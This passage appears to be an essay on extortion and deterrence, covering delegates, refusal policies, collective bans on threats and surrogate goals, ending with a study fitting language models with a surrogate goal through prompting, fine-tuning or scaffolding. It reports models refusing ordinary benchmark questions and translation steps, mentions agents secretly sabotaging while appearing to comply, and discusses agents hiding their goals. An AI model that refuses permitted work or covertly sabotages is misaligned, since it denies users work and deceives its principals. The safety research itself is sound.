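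In the first study of *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis and colleagues, 2025), 597 people reported ten private die rolls and earned between 1 and 6 US cents for each, depending on the number reported. Someone who always told the truth would earn 35 cents on average, while someone who always reported a six would earn 60. The researchers randomly assigned people either to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine to do it through one of three interfaces. One interface made them specify which number to report for each roll. Another used supervised learning, in which a machine learns from examples, so people could get false reports without spelling out a lie.

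Köbis and colleagues found that delegating to AI can increase dishonesty. The delegate in this first study had no conscience to overcome, which is roughly what Bob wants from Carol. But the lies cost the researchers only a few cents and hurt nobody else. The study also measured whether people misuse a delegate, not whether an opponent believes that a delegate would retaliate.

People don't always appoint the aggressive delegates that theory recommends. *Delegation with complements and substitutes* (Potters and Yang, 2019) describes an experiment by Huck and colleagues (2004) in which participants who owned competing firms chose pay schemes for their managers. Theory predicted that they would reward aggressive competition, but they mostly gave the managers the same interests as their own. The paper also notes that other experiments gave the theory more support. If owners hesitate to appoint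 aggressive managers when only profits are at stake, a principal with scruples about suffering may hesitate even more.

### The principal's responsibility

Bob appoints Carol because she would do what he refuses to do, so if she retaliates, he can hardly deny his part in it. A man who hires a killer is not excused because she held the weapon or was free to refuse, since he chose her for her willingness to kill, and her guilt does not reduce his.

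Bob has two better defences. He hopes that Carol will never have to act, and she would act only in response to a wrong. But he could say the same if he planned to press the button himself, so these are defences of deterrence, not of delegation. If it would be wrong for him to retaliate, it seems just as wrong to arrange for Carol to do it. Like a bluffing government, he relies on someone else's willingness to do what he thinks is wrong.

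Delegation avoids one of Kavka's problems. A good agent that can't intend to retaliate still has a good reason to appoint Carol now, and it can do so without corrupting itself. But Carol bears part of the moral burden. Bob benefits from her lack of scruples, so he has a reason to hope she never becomes a better person.

An agent that weighs all suffering equally doesn't care who retaliates. In the earlier example of a Special Deterrent Situation, an effective counter-threat reduced expected suffering from 500 units to 18. Suppose Carol provided that counter-threat but had a one-in-twenty chance of abusing her power and causing another 800 units. Expected suffering would then be 58 units, so appointing her would still be much better than doing nothing.

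An agent that cares only about suffering that it causes has to decide how much of a delegate's retaliation counts as its own, and the decision affects its leverage. In the 100-unit example, when B does the bargaining and delegates only the retaliation, it gets 30 units if it accepts full responsibility, 40 if it accepts half and 50 if it accepts none. Since B gets more by denying responsibility, it should be suspicious of its own arguments for doing so.

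For an agent bound by a rule, appointing Carol to retaliate is much like building a machine that does so, and a rule that forbids one will usually forbid the other. A rule against only the suffering an agent inflicts in person would permit appointing Carol, but it would also permit hiring a torturer.

### Alliances with a willing protector

Some agents would retaliate on a target's behalf without being appointed. For example, a powerful neighbour that wants peace nearby might punish anyone who attacks Bob. Bob didn't choose the neighbour's values or give it the means to retaliate, so he seems less responsible for what it does than for what Carol does. He also can't call it off, which makes its counter-threat more believable.

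The distinction becomes less clear as Bob gets more involved. He might merely benefit from his neighbour's policy, or he might sign a treaty, pay for the neighbour's weapons, or look for the most ruthless protector available. If he chooses a protector because it is willing to cause suffering, he has in effect appointed a delegate.

Bob may have to get more involved, because a protector's promise is often less credible than Carol's. Carol values Bob's money and reputation as he does, whereas a protector acts for its own reasons. If retaliating cost the protector $1,000 and brought it only $800 in benefits, Alice would expect it not to retaliate. Bob could promise it more than $200 for retaliating, but he would then be paying someone to cause suffering.

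An alliance may not give the target much leverage either, because the target usually still does its own bargaining. If B dreads its ally's retaliation as much as its own, it still settles for 30 units. If B minds only the suffering that it causes, and doesn't regard the ally's retaliation as its own doing, it can get 50 units and could give the ally up to 20 of them for protection.

A lone protector might charge nearly the full 20 units, leaving B hardly better off than if it had given in to A. Competition between protectors would probably lower the price. Threatening to withdraw protection unless B pays isn't extortion by the definition used here, since withdrawal only returns B to where it would be if the protector had left it alone. But threatening to attack B unless it pays more is extortion, and B has no counter-threat unless another protector is willing to intervene.

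## Protection that needs no counter-threat

A target that can't retaliate, and has nobody to retaliate for it, may still deter a threatener by refusing to pay. If Alice is sure that Bob won't pay, she has nothing to gain from threatening him.

### Never giving in

Bob's refusal doesn't have to be certain. Even if Alice has bound herself to press her button, he deters a $1,000 demand if she thinks he is at least two-thirds likely to refuse. The required probability rises with the size of the demand, reaching about 91 per cent for $5,000.

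A known policy of refusal can also improve the terms of a bargain. In the 100-unit example, A ends up at −5 and B at −45 if the talks fail. If A knows that B will never accept less than 50, A's best option is to take 50. B then does as well as a ruthless agent with a counter-threat, however much B would dread retaliating. But A could bind itself to accept nothing below 70, and then the outcome depends on who commits first.

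Whether refusing a threat is rational depends partly on one's decision theory. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann discusses causal decision theory, which tells an agent to choose whatever has the best effects from now on. A threatener that follows it might be unable to commit to a threat that would be bad for itself to carry out, so the target could ignore the threat. A target that follows it would give in whenever the threat was credible enough. Other theories also consider how a choice is linked to other people's predictions. If Alice can predict Bob well and wouldn't threaten someone who refuses, Bob should be the kind of agent that refuses, even if giving in looks better once a threat has arrived. However, Alice might reason in the same way that she should be the kind of agent that carries out threats.

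Governments have tried to make their refusal to pay ransoms credible by announcing it publicly, because a government that then pays loses credibility. Baumann says that all the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay terrorists, but that only the United States and Britain have kept it. He attributes the difference to circumstances, such as how much each country cares about its international prestige. The United States could also retaliate against kidnappers, so its experience doesn't show how well refusal works alone.

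Bob can reduce Alice's possible gain without refusing outright. Baumann suggests accumulating resources that are useless to threateners, such as knowledge, rather than money. Threatening Bob is also less attractive if he can pretend to comply while secretly sabotaging what Alice wanted.

### Threateners with an audience

Refusal works less well when other potential targets are watching. In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, Stuart Armstrong imagines a threatener with twenty targets. If one resists, the threatener can burn down that target's shop to show the other nineteen that the threats are serious, and so may even want someone to resist.

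Suppose Alice demands $1,000 from each of twenty people and can destroy any one person's fortune at a cost of $500. If one refuses, and punishing him persuades the rest to pay, she makes $18,500. If all twenty instead doubted her threat and bargained her down to $900 each, she would make only $18,000. The refuser's resolve doesn't protect him, because Alice punishes him to persuade the others, not to change his mind.

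Armstrong thinks the result depends on how many threateners and targets there are.

| Threateners | Targets | What Armstrong expects |
|---|---|---|
| One | One | No clear best policy; much depends on the individuals |
| One | Many | Extortion works well and is hard to resist |
| Many | One | The target has strong reason to resist, and threateners have no other targets to impress |
| Many | Many | Hard to predict, with several fairly stable outcomes |

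The third row describes a government facing many terrorist groups. Conceding to one group would encourage the others, so the government has reason to refuse even when refusing does great harm.

Armstrong's informal argument assumes that most of the audience will give in. If Alice has to punish every refuser to keep the others paying, she makes $500 when thirteen of the twenty refuse, but loses $1,000 when fourteen do. A policy of refusal therefore protects people much better once it is common, and gives little protection to a lone suffering-averse agent among people who usually pay.

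Refusing a bad trade is easier than resisting extortion. Armstrong uses "brinksmanship" for threatening to wreck a deal unless the other side improves its offer. Someone with a reputation for wrecking deals will get fewer and worse offers, because other people can choose not to deal with him. An extorter's victims usually can't avoid dealing with him.

### Refusing when others will suffer

An agent whose rule forbids only causing suffering can follow a policy of refusing to give in to threats, because Alice causes the suffering if she carries out her threat. Refusing doesn't threaten anyone, so even an agent that won't make threats can do it.

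An agent that weighs all suffering has more difficulty refusing threats. Suppose Alice demands $5,000 from Bob, who could otherwise use the money to prevent 50 units of suffering, at $100 per unit. Considering this threat alone, he should refuse if she threatens to cause fewer than 50 units and pay if she threatens more, so she can simply threaten to cause 1,000.

Bob might still do better with a policy of refusal. If a policy of always paying attracted one such demand, he would lose the equivalent of 50 units. If he always refused and Alice carried out her threat anyway with probability *q*, the expected suffering would be 1,000*q*. Refusing is better only if *q* is below 5 per cent. If paying would attract ten such demands, the threshold rises to 50 per cent.

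Keeping to the policy is harder than adopting it. Once Alice has bound herself and made her threat, paying her prevents 950 more units of suffering than refusing does, unless refusing discourages later threats. Bob is then in much the same position as Kavka's target, which had good reason to intend to retaliate but no good reason to do it. An agent that thinks causing harm is worse than allowing it may find refusing easier than retaliating, but one that weighs all suffering equally won't. Bob could make himself unable to pay, for example by putting his money in a trust that can't pay ransoms. If the trust made a mistake, it would probably only block an honest trade, whereas a retaliation device could hurt innocent people.

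### Punishing threats together

Potential targets can also agree to punish anyone who threatens one of them. Baumann mentions a pact in which two potential targets promise to support each other, and wider efforts to spread disapproval of extortion. An individual target then needs no counter-threat of its own, though the group still makes one. Whether a suffering-averse agent can support the group depends on how the group punishes threateners. Painless penalties would not conflict with the agent's aversion to suffering.

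Unlike a hired protector, a general rule can cover people whose values the enforcers don't share. Baumann distinguishes disapproval of extortion from disapproval of a particular threatened harm. If Alice threatens to mistreat animals, people who don't care about animals might not object to the harm, but they may still object to the extortion, which is the kind of support a suffering-averse minority needs most.

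Protection against extortion is a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they help pay for it. Suppose five neighbours can spend money on catching threateners, and every $100 one of them spends saves each of the five $30 in expected losses. If all five spend $100, each saves $150 and is $50 better off. But each gets back only $30 from their own $100, so each would rather leave the spending to the others.

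Baumann notes that the stakes are unequal and that more vulnerable agents will tend to contribute more. Suppose one of five neighbours is suffering-averse and saves $120 for every $100 spent, while the other four save $30 each. The averse neighbour will pay the $100 even if nobody else contributes, because it still ends up $20 ahead. It is safer, but its vulnerability leaves it paying for protection that the others get for free.

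Free-riding can help targets. Baumann considers a button that destroys $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If Alice threatens all ten at once, each may hold out in the hope that the others will pay. Paying is also less attractive if she might press the button anyway because someone else refused. But if the ten don't work together, she may be able to threaten them one at a time. Baumann isn't confident that dividing the loss among several people would help them.

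### Agreeing on a law against threats

Baumann's analysis helps explain why Moorhouse and MacAskill, in their Forethought essay, doubt whether everyone would accept and obey a law against threats. Extortion destroys value overall, so agents who don't know whether they will be threateners or targets have reason to oppose it, but agents who are confident that they will only be threateners may not.

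Suppose Alice expects to make $1,000 from threats on balance, and Bob expects to lose $1,300 to them. Both could benefit from a ban if Bob paid Alice between $1,000 and $1,300 to accept it. But this payment would closely resemble extortion, and Bob would gain at most $300. A ban agreed before anyone knew whether they would gain or lose from threats would protect him much better.

An agreed ban on threats could still break down. Its members have to agree on what counts as a threat and keep spending resources on enforcement. A member that becomes powerful enough to ignore punishment also has less reason to stay.

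Advanced AI might make some of this protection easier. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that superintelligence could enable "iron-clad contracts" and make agreements easy to negotiate. But the ability to make binding commitments would also help threateners. Moorhouse and MacAskill also note that a majority could ban things that only a minority values, so the outcome depends on how people make collective decisions. They conclude that it is worth trying hard to prevent threats that destroy value, even if this requires sacrifices.

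### Redirecting the threat

If threats can't be prevented, it may be possible to make them less harmful. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Baumann coined the term the following year.

Baumann, in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, imagines an agent that wants money but cares even more about staying alive. The agent adds the goal of preventing anyone from making a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. A threatener who would have threatened to kill the agent can now threaten to make the sphere instead. If the agent refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, the threatener makes the sphere and nobody dies.

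The agent must really mind the sphere, or threatening to make one would not influence it. It should otherwise behave as before, which is why Baumann chose something that almost never occurs naturally. He also suggests making the goal dormant, so that the agent minds spheres only when someone makes them to carry out a threat. The agent would then have to recognise threats reliably and distinguish them from offers of trade, which is hard.

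The surrogate goal should also be separate from the agent's other goals. Preventing murder would be a bad choice, since a death threat would then target both goals. A threatener who wants a bigger threat might add the original threat to the surrogate one. Baumann suggests having the agent mind larger spheres more, so that the threatener can raise the stakes by making a larger sphere instead.

### Keeping the threatener no worse off

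Alice will threaten the surrogate goal only if doing so is at least as good for her as making her original threat. Suppose Bob responds to both threats in the same way, and Alice has committed to carrying out whichever one she makes. She demands $1,000, and carrying out her original threat would cost her $500.

| Cost to Alice of the surrogate threat | Threat she prefers | Chance of payment above which threatening is worthwhile |
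|---|---|---|
| $600 | Original | 33% |
| $490 | Surrogate | 33% |
| $50 | Surrogate | 5% |

If the surrogate threat costs her $600 to carry out, the surrogate goal does nothing. If it costs $50, the surrogate goal attracts her threats but makes Bob a much more tempting target. Bob therefore wants the surrogate threat to cost her slightly less than the original.

Baumann thinks a surrogate goal should be as close to neutral as possible for the threatener. If it made threats less profitable, threateners might punish the agent for adopting it by attacking what the agent originally cared about. If it made threats more profitable, it would encourage extortion. Neutrality may not last. For example, a new mining technique could make platinum spheres cheaper.

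Private information makes the balance harder to strike. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the threatener may know more than the target about what each threat would cost. Suppose Bob knows only that Alice's original threat would cost her between $400 and $600, with every amount equally likely. A surrogate threat that costs her $490 has only a 55 per cent chance of being cheaper than the original. One that costs $400 will always be at least as cheap, but threatening Bob then becomes worthwhile if the chance of payment is above 29 per cent. Lowering the cost of the surrogate threat therefore makes Alice more likely to choose it but weakens Bob's bargaining position.

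### Convincing the threatener

A surrogate goal also fails if the threatener thinks it is a ruse. People usually infer what others want from their behaviour. An agent that avoids danger every day gives plenty of evidence that it wants to live. But an ideal surrogate goal never affects ordinary behaviour, so there is little evidence that the agent has it. Baumann notes that an agent could spend resources on preventing spheres to prove that it cares about them, but this would be wasteful.

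After adopting the new goal, the agent also has a reason to hide it, because advertising it invites people to threaten that goal. Baumann thinks it would be easier to announce the change beforehand. He is more hopeful about AI systems, since developers could give them surrogate goals from the start and make their goals transparent to everyone. If the threatener still doesn't believe the agent has the surrogate goal, it will make its original threat, and the agent is no worse off than it would be without the surrogate goal.

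Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that an agent might not keep such a goal. Once it cared about platinum spheres, it would have reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann thinks the agent could commit to keeping its new values, though he admits it isn't clear how.

### The same bargain with less at stake

A surrogate goal reduces the harm from an executed threat, but it does not restore bargaining power. In the 100-unit example, A's threat would impose a loss of 45 on B, and B settles for 30 units. If B adopts a surrogate goal and A threatens that instead, B's bargaining behaviour has to stay the same, so B still gets 30. B benefits only if the talks fail, because its original goals then lose nothing instead of 45. If talks fail one time in ten, B avoids an average loss of 4.5 units. Baumann says that the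 agent can still lose resources through extortion.

Surrogate goals are an example of a safe Pareto improvement, a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on Chicken, a game in which two players each choose to dare or swerve. The players make binding promises about what they will do and pay, which replace the game with a milder version where each payoff is 2.5 plus half the original.

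| Choices | Original payoffs | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 each | −2 each |
| One dares, the other swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| Both swerve | 3 each | 4 each |

The new payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as before. If they choose as they would have in the original game, neither does worse. But a player who dares still gets more than an opponent who swerves. If a suffering-averse agent would have swerved against an opponent who dared, it now gets 3 instead of 1, and its opponent still gets 5.

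This depends on the agents not raising their demands. DiGiovanni warns in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* that an agent might demand more, say 60 per cent of the resources instead of 50, because it expects any conflict to be milder. Others would then have less reason to take part. DiGiovanni suggests that an agent may need to adopt its surrogate goal before deciding what to demand. It would then really mind the threats it might face, so it would have no reason to take more risks.

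Bob might also combine a surrogate goal with a policy of refusal. Baumann suggests adopting the surrogate goal first, so that any punishment for refusing targets that goal. This could help an agent that can't bear to let others suffer. But if Bob refused more readily because the surrogate threat is harmless, Alice would get more by threatening the people he was trying to protect.

### Surrogate goals in language models

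In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models could behave as if they had a surrogate goal of preventing people from burning money. If a model gives in 30 per cent of the time when someone threatens to spend $100 on negative advertising, it should also give in 30 per cent of the time when someone threatens to burn $100.

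The researchers used GPT-4 to generate 101 scenarios, then filtered and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory or it will spread damaging rumours about his business. In the surrogate version, the company threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also had a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas, which the model was supposed to ignore. The researchers sampled 20 answers per scenario to estimate how often a model gave in.

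They compared three main approaches:

- **Prompting:** They explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** They trained GPT-3.5 further on 69 scenarios and tested it on the other 32. In one version, they trained it to answer surrogate threats with the responses it had originally given to ordinary ones.
- **Scaffolding:** A program asked the model in separate conversations to detect a surrogate threat, translate it into an ordinary one and respond to the translation. The model that made the final decision never saw the surrogate threat, so it couldn't refuse on the grounds that nobody would really get hurt. In a variant, the researchers also fine-tuned a model to do the translation.

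Fine-tuning matched the original behaviour best, with scaffolding a close second. Simple prompting did much worse. One weak result for scaffolding came from GPT-3.5, which refused to translate so many threats that only 55 of the 101 scenarios had usable answers.

The researchers also tested whether the surrogate goal made the models more likely to prevent money from burning when nobody was making threats. They compared the models' choices with and without the goal in 1,216 other scenarios where the model could prevent money from burning, and roughly estimated how much behaviour changed.

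| Method | Change in behaviour outside threats |
|---|---|
| Scaffolding | At most 1–5%, depending on the model |
| Simple prompt, with written reasoning | A little over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | About 9% |
| Simple prompt, without written reasoning | More than 10% |

Fine-tuning and scaffolding had little or no effect on standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding. The simple prompt sometimes lowered scores, especially for Claude 3 Opus, apparently because that model refused more questions. Oesterheld and colleagues favour scaffolding, which matched the original responses nearly as well as fine-tuning and had the fewest side effects.

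These results show that a surrogate goal can be built into a language model's responses, at least in simple cases. The models could only give in or refuse, and every surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary equivalent. The researchers also had to adjust the prompts beforehand, because some models seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the task trivial, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats. The models they tested, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now several generations old.

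The experiment didn't include a live threatener, so it can't show whether a threatener would believe the model had the surrogate goal, or choose to threaten that goal. The tested model was meant to respond equally to both kinds of threat, and both cost the threatener the same amount, so a threatener would have no reason to prefer the harmless one. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to ordinary threats. But if a threatener overlooked the surrogate goal, this change could affect how the agent responded to a threat of real harm.
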